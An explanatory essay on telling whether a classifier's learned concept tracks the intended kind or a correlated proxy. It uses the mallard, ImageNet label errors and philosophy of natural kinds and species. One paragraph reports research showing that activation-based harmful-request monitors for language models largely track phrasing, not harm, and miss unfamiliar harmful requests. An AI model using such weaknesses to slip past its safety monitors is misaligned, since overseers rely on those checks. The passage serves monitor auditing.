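# Telling whether a model's concept tracks the intended kind or a correlated surface property

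## What a learned concept is, and why accuracy does not settle what it tracks

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Its makers show it many labelled examples and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. High accuracy means the classifier has picked up something that distinguishes the categories in those pictures, but it doesn't show what that something is. Finding out is the job of an auditor, a person who checks what a model does before or while others depend on it.

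Suppose a classifier learned the word "mallard" from photographs of ducks on water, most of them males in breeding plumage, which have glossy green heads. The classifier does well on new photographs from the same collection. It may have learned the species, *Anas platyrhynchos*, but it may equally have learned "green-headed duck", "male mallard" or "duck on a pond", because all four concepts give nearly the same answers on photographs like these.

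Suppose the test consists of 500 photographs of mallards, 450 of them green-headed drakes and 50 of them brown hens, plus 500 photographs of other ducks without green heads. A classifier that answers "mallard" whenever it finds a green head scores 95% but misses every mallard hen. More generally, a classifier that follows a rival rule exactly scores 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of test pictures on which that rule and the intended category disagree. If the test includes few hens, *d* is small and the score is high. More pictures from the same source would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same *d*.

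NABirds, a set of more than 48,000 photographs of 400 North American bird species, is lopsided in this way. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Sridharan counted 10,131 images labeled "male" and 1,163 labeled "female". The true imbalance may be smaller, because many photographs have no sex label and females are often hard to tell from immature males. Still, a model trained on such a set could classify many of the images correctly by relying on male plumage.

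The remedy is to look for separating cases, which are test cases where the intended category and a rival reading give different answers. Six photographs show how this works for the mallard.

| Photograph | Mallard (the species) | Green-headed duck | Male mallard | Duck on a pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake in breeding plumage, on a pond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hen, on a pond | yes | no | no | yes |
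| Drake in dull summer plumage, on a pond | yes | no, or barely | yes | yes |
| Male northern shoveler in breeding plumage, on a pond | no | yes | no | yes |
| White Pekin drake, on a pond | yes, if domestic forms count | no | yes, if domestic forms count | yes |
| Drake in breeding plumage, on a city street | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first photograph can't show which property the model is following, and most of the collection is like it. The hen matters most because, without her, a tester could add summer drakes, shovelers, Pekins and street scenes, rule out colour and background, and still not know whether the model had learned the species or only its males. If the model rejects the hen, though, it might be following either sex or head colour, and the tester needs a summer drake or a shoveler to tell which.

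Some of these cases are not clear-cut. According to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Mallard Similar Species Comparison*, the drake outside the breeding season is browner, like a hen, but often keeps a trace of green on the head, so the tester has to pick a photograph without any green there. The shoveler is a clearer case because, although it also has a green head, it has a much larger and wider bill than a mallard's, a white chest and chestnut sides. The street scene is a fair test too, since the birdwatching site eBird lists city parks and backyard creeks among the places where mallards turn up.

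The white Pekin, a farm duck that descends from the mallard and breeds with it, is the awkward case. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An intercross population study reveals genes associated with body size*, crossed the two and raised 1,026 second-generation ducks. Of these, 250 were white, close to the quarter expected if a single recessive variant causes white plumage. They traced the whiteness to an extra stretch of about 6,600 DNA letters in one pigment gene, *MITF*, though they add that the mechanism still needs a functional test. So a small genetic change removes the green head and the rest of the drake's colouring from a bird of mallard descent. A photograph can't settle whether that bird should be labelled "mallard", because the answer depends on what the people who use the label want from it.

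### What training puts into a model

A label is the word attached to an example. In training, a learning algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to reduce the error. The algorithm receives only pixels and labels. If two concepts fit the labels equally well, the error is the same for both, and which one the network learns depends on factors such as its architecture and starting weights, which engineers call its inductive biases.

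Philosophers have long distinguished a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from falling under it (a cat is an animal, usually has four legs, and so on). Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that people use the meaning to label pictures, but the network receives only part of the extension, which is compatible with many meanings. For example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Räz also argues that accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has found the right concepts, because a model, including an ordinary scientific one, can predict successfully without representing its subject adequately.

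The labels can be wrong too, in which case accuracy measures agreement with the errors. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check the 13,450 wild-animal photographs in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, for years a standard benchmark for image classifiers. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong. At least 48 of the 50 pictures labelled as the black-footed ferret, a rare and nocturnal species, showed something else, nearly always a pet ferret indoors. On this class, a model that had learned to detect ferrets in living rooms would have scored far higher than one that recognised the rare species perfectly.

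For an auditor, a learned concept is whatever in a trained model makes it treat some inputs as alike. This definition assumes nothing about understanding or consciousness. An auditor can look for a concept in the model's behaviour, its internal variables or both. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, names two behavioural roles of a concept. It separates the things it applies to from those it does not, and it lets its owner do something further, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees. The child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones, and a classifier may recognise male ducks fairly well but females poorly.

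For each picture, every unit in a network computes a number called its activation. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions in which the activations change together. If the activations are *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and the direction is *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, then the sum *v*₁*a*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ measures how far along the direction a picture lies. To find a direction for "mallard", researchers can collect the activations for pictures with and without mallards, fit a flat boundary between the two groups, and take the direction perpendicular to it.

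A direction computed from examples of a concept can still track a correlated property. Freiesleben gives the example of a "basketball" direction computed from pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things, so the direction may represent "orange" instead. Under Freiesleben's test, a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must also remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. The same test applies to probes and sparse autoencoders, two common tools for looking inside a network.

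### Cue, criterion and proxy

A cue is evidence that something belongs to a category, and a criterion is what makes it belong. A green head is a cue that a bird is a mallard. Biologists and philosophers disagree about the criterion. Candidates include shared ancestry, interbreeding and clusters of properties that occur together for causal reasons, but head colour is not one of them.

None of those candidates is visible in a photograph, so a classifier that works from pixels has to rely on cues, as a birdwatcher does. A green head is a very good cue, and it is reasonable to use it, but it is a mistake to treat it as what makes a duck a mallard. The difference matters when the evidence conflicts. If the green head is only a cue, a shoveler's enormous bill outweighs it, and a hen's markings can make up for its absence. Freiesleben makes a similar complaint about a well-known picture of a panda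 that a network classified as a gibbon after researchers had added faint noise. Even if some of the texture now looked gibbon-like to the network, the animal's shape should have outweighed it.

A network can also use cues that people don't. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use overall shape, which is part of the definition, or shoelaces, which people notice too. It might also use a fine knitted texture that people ignore but that is typical of sweaters everywhere, or a background colour that happens to go with sweaters in one dataset. The texture would still work on new sweaters, but the background colour would fail on photographs taken against a different background.

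The intended kind is the category that the people who train, use or audit the model mean by a word. A proxy is a property that goes with the intended kind in the data but does not determine what belongs to it. Green heads and ponds are both proxies for "mallard". Calling a property a proxy is not a criticism, since a proxy can be a reasonable cue or an accident of who took the pictures. The pond is a bit of both, because mallards live on water but so do many other ducks.

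Some categories are natural kinds, which support many inferences because of how the world is and not only because of how we label it. We can infer much more about a bird's diet, moult, eggs and the ducks it can breed with from knowing that it is a mallard than from knowing that it is a duck with a green head. But "male mallard" also supports many inferences, so a model can learn a useful category that is still the wrong one if its users mean the species.

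### Correlation, reliance and coincidence

People who say that a model "has learned green heads" may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

They may mean that green heads and the label "mallard" go together in the data. An auditor can establish this by counting photographs, without running a model. Luccioni and Rolnick did this kind of counting for ImageNet. All the pictures labelled "jay" showed jays, but 62% showed the blue jay, one of 49 species. In five classes of fish, 61.6% of the pictures included people, often anglers holding up their catch. An auditor can use such figures to identify the shortcuts available to a model, but not to show that any model took one.

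They may mean that the model relies on green heads. To find out, the auditor has to intervene by recolouring the head, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The standard example of reliance, which Freiesleben also uses, is a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

They may instead mean that the model's category coincides with the proxy, so that it accepts green-headed ducks of any species and rejects mallards without green heads. Showing this requires cases that separate the proxy from the intended kind, like those in the table.

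A model's concept may not track a surface property that was common in its training examples, even if the model relies on that property as evidence. A model trained almost entirely on green-headed mallards may still identify them by the yellow bill, in which case recolouring the head makes no difference. Another may become much less confident when the green is removed, yet still accept hens, which lack green heads, and reject drake shovelers, which have them. This second model relies on head colour without confusing it with the species, just as a competent birdwatcher would hesitate over a drake with a brown head. An auditor who ran only the recolouring test could wrongly report that this model had learned "green-headed duck".

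People train and monitor models through concepts such as "harm", so if a concept tracks something else, the training or monitoring will too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of several language models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on fresh requests from the same collections. The researchers then had the harmful requests rewritten to keep the phrasing but remove the harm ("How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread"), and the classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When the same harmless content was phrased differently, accuracy on the two collections they tried rose again to between 83% and 100%. Innocent questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), set off false alarms 40–80% of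 the time. The classifiers also missed harmful requests, and those trained on one set of forbidden questions caught at most 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection they had not been trained on. A company that used such a classifier as its safety monitor would in large part be monitoring style, although the language models themselves may well distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than the classifiers do.

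An auditor first establishes what people mean by the word and what unites the members of the category, because this determines which cases can distinguish the intended concept from a correlated property. The auditor then tests the model on cases that vary background, colour, sex and age, and checks what it infers about a thing after categorising it. Next, the auditor searches for the concept in the model's activations and intervenes on any candidate to see whether the answers depend on it. The auditor needs these results to judge whether a wrong answer is a mistake in applying the intended concept or evidence of a different one.

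## Deciding which category people intend

An auditor can't test whether a classifier learned "mallard" until someone specifies which ducks should count. A birdwatcher, a geneticist and a poultry farmer may all use the word correctly and still disagree about whether a white Pekin is a mallard.

### Samples and experts

In the early 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people don't carry definitions of words like "water" and "gold" in their heads. If they are right, an auditor can't find out which category people intend just by asking for a definition. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, identical to Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and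 a double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and experiences when they said "water". Putnam held that the person on Earth was still talking about H2O and the double about XYZ.

On this view a word gets its reference through samples. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", and from then on the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the definition doesn't hold, because the speaker meant the stuff that people mostly call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science, so people can misapply a word for centuries without knowing it. Putnam's condition also covers imaginary cases. For every possible world *W* and every *x* in *W*, *x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world. If Earth's lakes had held XYZ, they would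 not have held water, whatever people called it. Kripke calls a term "rigid" if it keeps its reference across possible worlds in this way.

Under the theory, "mallard" refers to the birds that people originally named and to everything of the same species, so a population of mallards that lost its green heads would still be mallards.

Putnam added that most speakers can't apply the test themselves. He said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were identical, yet he meant elms when he said "elm" because other people know the difference. Similarly, people who wear or sell gold rings rely on the few who can tell whether the metal is really gold. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who types "mallard" under a photograph is usually relying on ornithologists in the same way, so the intended kind may be one that the labeller couldn't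 reliably recognise. But labellers don't always defer to experts, and a visitor to a park may just mean "the ones with green heads".

If Putnam is right, an auditor can't discover the intended kind by looking inside the model. Suppose a company sells the same bird classifier in Britain and the United States, and one of its outputs is "goldfinch". The copies have identical weights, but British and American customers use that word for different species, so the same answer to the same photograph could be right in one country and wrong in the other.

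### What pointing leaves open

A mallard drake on a pond is also a duck, a bird, a male and an adult. Someone who points at it and says "mallards are the same kind of thing as this" hasn't said which kind they mean. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to be naming the bird as, for example, a member of a species, and pointing alone doesn't convey that. The problem is less obvious in the water example because Putnam's relation is "the same *liquid*", and the word "liquid" already rules out many readings.

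More samples help rule out categories. Adding a hen rules out "male", and adding a shoveler as a non-member rules out "duck". But a list of samples always fits more than one category. If it includes no mottled ducks (close relatives of mallards that look much like mallard hens), it fits "mallard" and "mallard or mottled duck" equally well.

A defender of the theory can answer that the speaker also has a description in mind, such as "that species". This seems right, but it gives up some of the original claim, since part of what fixes the reference is then in the speaker's head. The description is useful to an auditor because people can write it down.

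### Do people follow the hidden nature?

Kripke and Putnam relied on their own sense of how people use words. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt tested how people decide what counts as water. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), she found that adults' beliefs about how much H2O a liquid contains did not closely match their judgements about whether it is water. They thought tea and saliva were almost entirely H2O but didn't count them as water, though they did count sewer water and radiator water, which they thought contained much less. A liquid's source, location and function seemed to matter as well as its chemistry. Later experiments by Tobia and colleagues (2020) suggest that people use different information in different contexts, and that an experimenter can shift their judgements by changing the context.

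The damage to Putnam's theory is debatable. He could reply that tea is water with something added, and that people don't call it "water" because "tea" is more informative. Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that the everyday word "water" simply means H2O, whatever chemists mean by it. An auditor should therefore be slow to assume that users care about a kind's hidden nature. One simple check is to show a few intended users photographs of awkward cases (a Pekin, a duckling, a decoy, a likely hybrid) and ask which they would want the model to call a mallard. Because context affects people's answers, the auditor should first describe the job the model will do.

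### Categories made for different purposes

Since 1981 the philosopher John Dupré has argued that everyday categories often cut across biological ones, and for good reasons. One of his examples, retold in *Disorder* (Dupré 2025), is cedar. To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and repels moths, which makes it good for lining chests. In Europe it generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, in the pine family. Americans often use the eastern red cedar, a juniper, for the same purposes, while the rot-resistant western red cedar belongs to the cypress family. No botanical group contains these trees and leaves out the other conifers, but a carpenter who sorts wood this way isn't making a botanical error.

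Lilies are another example. The flowers people call lilies belong to several genera, and their botanical relatives include onions and garlic, which nobody calls lilies. Putnam's own example was the lemon, and he supposed that lemons share a genetic structure that makes them lemons. Dupré's counterexample is the Meyer lemon, which people ordinarily call a lemon even though it is a cross between a citron and a mandarin–pomelo hybrid.

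Dupré calls his position promiscuous realism. He holds that there are many ways to divide organisms into kinds, that the kinds overlap, and that many of them are real in the sense that their members share properties that support predictions. The best division depends on what the person classifying wants to do.

Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, accepts the examples but not the conclusion. He argues that ordinary language isn't meant to pick out natural kinds, so its failure to match biology is no evidence that nature lacks a single best division. The examples of cedar and lily count against Putnam's account of what words mean, but not against the older realist claim that scientific kinds have essences, meaning inner properties that all and only their members share. A realist can treat everyday words as a rough guide to where such kinds might be, more reliable in some areas than in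 others.

Dupré answers that science also has more than one way to classify the same things. Biologists use more than two dozen definitions of a species, based on ancestry, ecology, physiology or genetics, and he sees no reason to expect one of them to serve every legitimate purpose.

An auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute. Both philosophers agree that "cedar" can mean one thing in a workshop and another in a herbarium. A wood-identification model that groups all three trees together has learned the carpenter's category but not the botanist's. The philosophers disagree about whether "mallard", used by a biologist, has one best meaning for the auditor to find, or several, with the right one depending on the biologist's purpose.

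### Are whales fish?

The most debated case is the whale. *Notes on Kripke "Naming and Necessity," Lecture 3, Part 2 of 2* (2024), a reader's commentary, describes Kripke's view that people who once classed whales as fish were mistaken, because "fish" kept its meaning when scientists found out what fish and mammals really are. The commentary objects that the earlier speakers may have been using a different concept, and that only research into how they used the word could show whether they were.

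Dupré goes further in *Are Whales Fish?*. He thinks whales used to be fish and no longer are, because educated speakers stopped applying the word to them. Nobody discovered this, since "fish" was never a scientific term. Dictionaries define fish as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding sea, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen from the water through its gills. Sharks and salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to lampreys. Biologists did discover that whales are mammals, but for Dupré that leaves open whether they are also fish. We could have taught children that whales are mammalian fish. Laporte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, also rejects the traditional view that scientists discovered that whales are not fish.

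The argument resurfaced in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. This round began with a half-joking Twitter thread by Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* recounts that Soares found the "definitional gymnastics" needed to exclude dolphins from the fish category "staggering". He pointed out that if ancestry defines the word "fish", then mammals are fish too, because they descend from fish.

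The fullest answer is the essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, which tries to explain why grouping by descent is more than a biologist's taste. An animal's genome is a common cause of its other features. If you see a blowhole, you become more confident that the animal has flippers. But once you know that it is a dolphin, the blowhole tells you nothing further about flippers:

P(flippers | dolphin, blowhole) = P(flippers | dolphin)

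If you know that an animal is a dolphin, you can already infer what you would have learned from its blowhole. You can also infer many features that nobody used to define "dolphin", such as warm blood, eyelids, nursing, sleeping with half the brain at a time and the number of bones in the skeleton. "Finned swimmy animals" share some features because life in water favours certain shapes, but you can infer little else from that category because the animals with gills differ systematically from those with blowholes.

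The essay also answers Soares's point about ancestry. Fish are a paraphyletic group, meaning one that includes a common ancestor but leaves out some of its descendants, in this case the land vertebrates and their descendants. The essay argues that such groups are acceptable when the omitted branch has changed a great deal. Putting dolphins back among the fish while leaving out horses would join two separate parts of the tree. A commenter on *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* found that guppies and dolphins last shared an ancestor about 435 million years ago, and guppies and sharks about 473 million. If distance of relationship were the only test, sharks would have to be removed from the fish before dolphins. This would defeat an argument based on ancestry alone, but not the essay's argument, which treats ancestry as a good but imperfect guide to overall similarity.

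The essay cites useful historical evidence against Dupré. Aristotle listed cetaceans separately from fishes in the fourth century BCE, so people could see the difference without modern science. But Aristotle was a naturalist, and his usage is weak evidence of what English sailors meant. Dupré quotes the eighteenth-century writer Oliver Goldsmith, who called whales and oysters fishes because everybody else did.

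Soares later wrote that he largely agreed with the criticism, but he still saw nothing wrong with a person who explains that their "fish" is meant for predicting whether an animal has a backbone. That seems sensible. If a model's users want to infer anatomy, whales belong with the mammals, for the reasons given in the essay. Other users may want something else. Dupré mentions a nineteenth-century court case in New York over whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil, where the category was meant to settle who paid. A model trained on the commercial records of that period might class whales with fish and match what the merchants meant.

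### How far folk and scientific categories agree

Despite these examples, everyday and scientific categories often match very well for conspicuous local animals. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in New Guinea in the late 1920s, recalled that the people he lived among had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished in their area. The match is striking because neither side had learned the categories from the other. It is also a favourable case, since birds that live side by side usually differ clearly, whereas populations spread across a continent can shade into one another.

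The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that many societies' basic plant and animal categories follow the same natural gaps that biologists notice. Wilson (1999), in *Species*, summarises experiments in which Scott Atran compared how strongly Maya in Guatemala and college students in the American Midwest drew inferences at different levels of classification. The two groups were surprisingly similar, and both favoured a level that Atran calls the "generic species", which doesn't separate the biologist's species from the genus above it. This makes no difference where only one species of a genus lives nearby, but a single pond may hold several species of the duck genus *Anas*. A person who is content with "duck" may not have intended anything as narrow as *Anas platyrhynchos*.

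Agreement is weaker for larger groups. In the 1960s the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer asked why the Kalam of the New Guinea highlands didn't count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird. Their word *yakt* covered flying birds and bats, and the cassowary had its own category. Part of the reason was that the cassowary doesn't fly and its feathers look like hair. But it also had a special place in Kalam ideas about kinship and the forest, with its own rules for hunters. If someone trained a model on Kalam labels and tested it against a zoologist's definition of "bird", some of its answers about bats and cassowaries would be marked wrong even though the Kalam would consider them correct.

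### Labels that miss their own species

Nobody settled these matters in advance for ImageNet, the benchmark whose wild-animal pictures Luccioni and Rolnick had experts check. Its class names came from WordNet, a database of English words, and often combine a common name with a Latin one. The pictures came from Google Image Search, which relied on photographers' descriptions. Members of the public then confirmed the labels, and no wildlife expert took part in building the dataset.

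The class "kit fox, *Vulpes macrotis*" is meant for a particular species, but 92% of its pictures showed young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for any young fox. In the class "goldfinch, *Carduelis carduelis*", a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, 90% of the pictures were wrong, and most of those showed the American goldfinch, *Spinus tristis*. In the "leaf beetle" class, 52% were wrong, mostly showing other beetles sitting on leaves. Some were ladybirds, which have their own class.

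The experts checked only ImageNet's validation pictures, which developers use for testing. Each class has 50 of these, so only four of the "kit foxes" were kit foxes. As with the black-footed ferrets, a model that had learned the wrong category, "young fox", would outscore one that recognised the species. The validation pictures are supposed to be representative of the whole collection, so the training pictures may have similar faults. If they do, a model could learn the labels perfectly and miss the species. That would be the fault of the people who named one category and supplied pictures of another.

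Putnam allowed for an occasional bad sample, such as a glass of gin mistaken for water, but assumed that most samples are good. In the kit fox class most are bad, and *Vulpes macrotis* remains the target only because of the Latin name and the zoologists who know how to apply it. The goldfinch class is subtler, because calling *Spinus tristis* a goldfinch is correct in American English, and the label is wrong only if the Latin name defines the class. In both classes the division of linguistic labour broke down because the labellers used words that depend on experts, and no expert checked the result.

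Experts could not have applied some of the class definitions reliably either. Luccioni and Rolnick's annotators found 11.5% of the wild-animal classes unclear, and 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose. "Tusker" and "African elephant" are also separate, although most tuskers are African elephants. A model that answers "African elephant" for a picture labeled "tusker" is marked wrong even if the animal is an African elephant.

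One expert annotator noted that they wouldn't personally call a katydid a cricket, but that people in Britain call katydids "bush-crickets". The expert concluded that a model which calls a katydid a cricket isn't necessarily wrong, because it depends on whether "cricket" means the family Gryllidae, the "true crickets", or the much larger suborder Ensifera. The annotators worked independently and the majority decided, with ties going in favour of the existing label. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the answers were therefore judgement calls even among specialists, and the tie rule makes the overall error rate of 12.3% a lenient estimate.

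Correcting the labels would not fully repair the dataset, because many of the misfiled pictures show species for which ImageNet has no class. Luccioni and Rolnick think these pictures would need replacing, including most of the pictures in some classes. ImageNet has also gone through several versions, so before relying on a score for kit foxes, an auditor should look at the pictures for that class in the copy actually used.

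### Writing the target down

A short written specification would have prevented much of this. It should state whose usage of the term it follows, give examples of clear members and non-members, and list the cases it leaves undecided. The example below is for an imaginary survey of wild ducks in the north-eastern United States.

| Entry | Specification for "mallard" |
|---|---|
| Whose usage governs | The survey's ornithologists, following a named checklist in a named edition |
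| Clear members | Wild *Anas platyrhynchos* of either sex and any age, including hens, ducklings and drakes in summer plumage |
| Clear non-members | Northern shovelers; American black ducks; white Pekins and other farm ducks; decoys and drawings |
| Left undecided | Apparent hybrids between mallards and American black ducks |

The first entry resolves disputes that the examples don't cover. It needs an edition or a date because usage changes, as it did for whales, and biologists revise their checklists. The survey's designers could have chosen differently. Researchers studying mallard genetics might count the Pekin as a member, and a phone app for families might accept "duck", as ordinary visitors do.

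The examples in the next two rows provide the information that pointing leaves out, so it is useful to choose cases that someone reading the word carelessly would misclassify.

Hybrids go in the last row because there may be no right answer for them. Mallards and American black ducks interbreed, and their offspring can show any mixture of the two. Dupré (2001) gives a similar example from plants in *In Defence of Classification*. He says there may be no fact of the matter whether a certain coneflower is *Rudbeckia hirta*, *Rudbeckia triloba* or a hybrid, although it certainly isn't a fish. Distinguishing species can still be useful despite such cases. American oaks have exchanged genes for long periods but remain recognisably different trees, and foresters have good reason to keep them apart. A hen in a blurred photograph, by contrast, has a definite species that the picture doesn't show,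 so the auditor should record it as unidentifiable, not undecided.

Undecided cases can't serve as separating cases, since they have no correct label under the intended category for the model to match. They can also distort a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, 40 of them hybrids, and the model is right on 912 of the other 960, an accuracy of 95% on the decided cases. If the auditor forced a label onto every hybrid, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 91.2% to 95.2%, depending on labels that nobody can defend. It is better to leave the hybrids out of the score and report the model's answers to them separately.

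Before testing, two or three of the intended users should independently apply the specification to the same photographs. Where they disagree, either the wording needs revising or the case belongs in the last row. The auditor should finalize that row before seeing the model's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to call any embarrassing mistake a borderline case.

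## What makes animals members of one species, and what each theory tells a tester to check

The survey's specification counts drakes, hens and ducklings as mallards, but it doesn't explain what makes them one species. It can't be appearance alone, because a mallard hen looks more like a mottled duck than like her mate. Philosophers of biology have proposed several explanations, and testers who accept different ones will want different photographs and labels.

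### Why no list of traits defines a mallard

A list of traits could define a species only if every member had all of them and no other animal did. Magnus (2011), in *Drakes, seadevils, and similarity fetishism*, uses the mallard to show why no such list works. A one-legged mallard doesn't walk like a duck and a mute one doesn't quack, but both are still mallards. Adding anatomical or biochemical details doesn't help, since some mallard will lack those too. Removing every trait that some mallard lacks would eliminate the green head, which hens don't have, and flight, which ducklings can't do, and the remaining traits would fit many other ducks.

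Close resemblance isn't enough to make animals one species either. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (Ereshefsky and Matthen, 2005) describes two groups of fruit flies, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that are almost indistinguishable and live in overlapping areas. Each group breeds only within itself, so biologists count them as two species. By contrast, biologists count two forms of hemlock as one species, though one is a shrubby mountain tree and the other a tall tree of lower ground. An offshoot of either form takes on the other's form when it grows in the other's surroundings.

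Brigandt, in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, holds that no internal feature of an organism, genetic or visible, can define its species, because other members of the species have different features or may evolve them. Such a feature can only help diagnose the species. So a genetic marker might be a much better cue than a green head, but it still wouldn't be the criterion for membership.

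Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, trace the difficulty to what biology studies. Electrons are alike in every way that matters to a physicist, so any one can represent the rest. Tigers differ from one another, and natural selection works on some of those differences, so a biologist can't ignore them.

### Boyd's clusters and mechanisms

In 1988 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account of kinds that needs no defining trait. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters (HPCs). Homeostasis is the physiologist's word for the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Leaving aside some further clauses, an HPC exists when two conditions hold:

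1. The properties in some family *F* occur together in an important number of cases, although nothing in logic requires them to.
2. Something like homeostasis explains why they do. Either some of the properties in *F* tend to bring the others with them, or underlying mechanisms tend to maintain them all, or both.

The kind consists of both the cluster and the mechanisms. For species, Boyd's mechanisms include interbreeding, reproductive isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures and limits on how an embryo can develop.

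A mallard's physiology keeps its webbed feet, flat bill and waterproof feathers together throughout its life, and breeding produces the same combination in the next generation. No single property is necessary, so a one-legged mallard is still a mallard. These mechanisms explain why the combination isn't a coincidence and why "mallard" is what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called projectable. Someone who has examined a few mallards can predict better than chance what the others will be like.

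The account became popular because it allows exceptions, which a definition by essence does not, and because it bases the grouping on causes rather than human habit.

### The objection from stable forms

Hens are harder for Boyd than one-legged birds, because half the species differs from the other half in the same ways every generation. Biologists call the stable occurrence of distinct forms within a species polymorphism. Ereshefsky and Matthen build their objection to HPC theory on it, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

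1. On Boyd's account, organisms form a kind because they share enough properties to support inferences from some members to the others, and the mechanisms matter because they keep the members similar.
2. Many species consist of distinct forms that recur generation after generation.
3. These differences are a normal product of how the species lives and reproduces. They aren't failures of the mechanisms that keep members alike.
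4. No acceptable redescription of the forms makes them similar after all.
5. So similarity among the members can't be what defines the species.

Many species include animals with distinct forms. A May beetle is a larva, then a pupa, then a winged adult. In some ant species, a soldier is nearly 200 times the size of a worker and has a different head. In every mammal species, males and females differ in organs, sex cells and often behaviour.

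The claim that these differences aren't failures needs more defence. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had explained variation within a kind as the result of imperfect copying and unsteady environments. That may explain a mallard's deformed foot, but it doesn't explain the differences between hens and drakes. Selection can also produce variety directly. If very slow, strong animals and very fast, fragile ones both do better than those in between, the population will tend to split into two types. Biologists call this disruptive selection, and Ereshefsky and Matthen regard the difference between the sexes as an obvious case of it.

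Boyd never required complete similarity, and a drake and a hen share their feet, their general build and much else. A defender of Boyd might therefore reject the opening premise. Martínez, in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*, gives two reasons against this reply. First, in species with extreme differences between the sexes, what males and females share probably wouldn't distinguish them from related species. Second, accepting the reply would mean treating the difference between a queen ant and a worker like the spread of heights among men, although only the ants come in a few sharply separate types that need their own explanation.

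Another response is to give up on the species and treat a group such as male elk as the real kind, since male elk resemble one another well enough. Ereshefsky and Matthen call this the splitting manoeuvre. They object that nobody can fully explain why male elk have large antlers without mentioning female elk, because the antlers arguably result from competition and choice in mating. They add that the males of one species may resemble the males of a closely related species more than their own females. The same can happen with females, as a mallard hen looks more like a mottled duck hen than like a mallard drake.

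The two philosophers also object that Boyd gives too little weight to ancestry. He discusses lineages that arose separately from crosses between other species, and he is willing to count them as one species because they are similar and evolve in similar ways. Most taxonomists would call such a group artificial. A species evolves by passing information from one generation to the next, and unconnected lineages can't pass it to each other. The disagreement is about whether similarity or descent should decide membership when the two conflict, which can happen even when every animal looks the same.

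### Population structure theory

A biologist who follows Ereshefsky and Matthen's alternative, population structure theory, starts with the population and tries to explain how traits are distributed in it, including how many forms there are and in what proportions. Uniformity is only one possible distribution. The biologist therefore looks for mechanisms that keep organisms alike, but also for "heterotic" mechanisms, which produce differences, and "heterostatic" ones, which maintain them.

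Their main example is the biologist E. O. Wilson's explanation of ant castes. A colony faces several kinds of emergency, and each caste deals best with one of them. If a colony has too many ants of one caste, it has too few of another and becomes vulnerable. Wilson concluded that the more specialised and efficient a caste becomes, the fewer of its members a colony will have. No description of a typical ant could explain those proportions. Wilson relied on competition between colonies, but a theory of this type can instead rely on selection on individuals, as R. A. Fisher's did when he explained the roughly equal numbers of males and females in many species.

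On this view, species membership depends on genealogy. A bird is a mallard because it belongs to a particular lineage of populations, and its appearance is only evidence that it does. The lineage can survive the loss of any trait. It can even contain different mechanisms, as in a ring species, a chain of populations around a mountain range or a continent. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but populations far apart on the ring can't produce offspring together. Mayr counted such a chain as one species because genes can still pass along it.

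Population structure theory gives the better account of why hens are mallards, and it matches what taxonomists do. It is less helpful about boundaries, since taxonomists still have to decide when one lineage has become two, and hybrids between mallards and black ducks are still hard to classify. Descent also couldn't serve as a general account of biological kinds. Wilson and colleagues point out that ecologists generalise about predators, which don't form a lineage or any other connected whole. An account that works for "mallard" may not work for a category whose members have separate origins.

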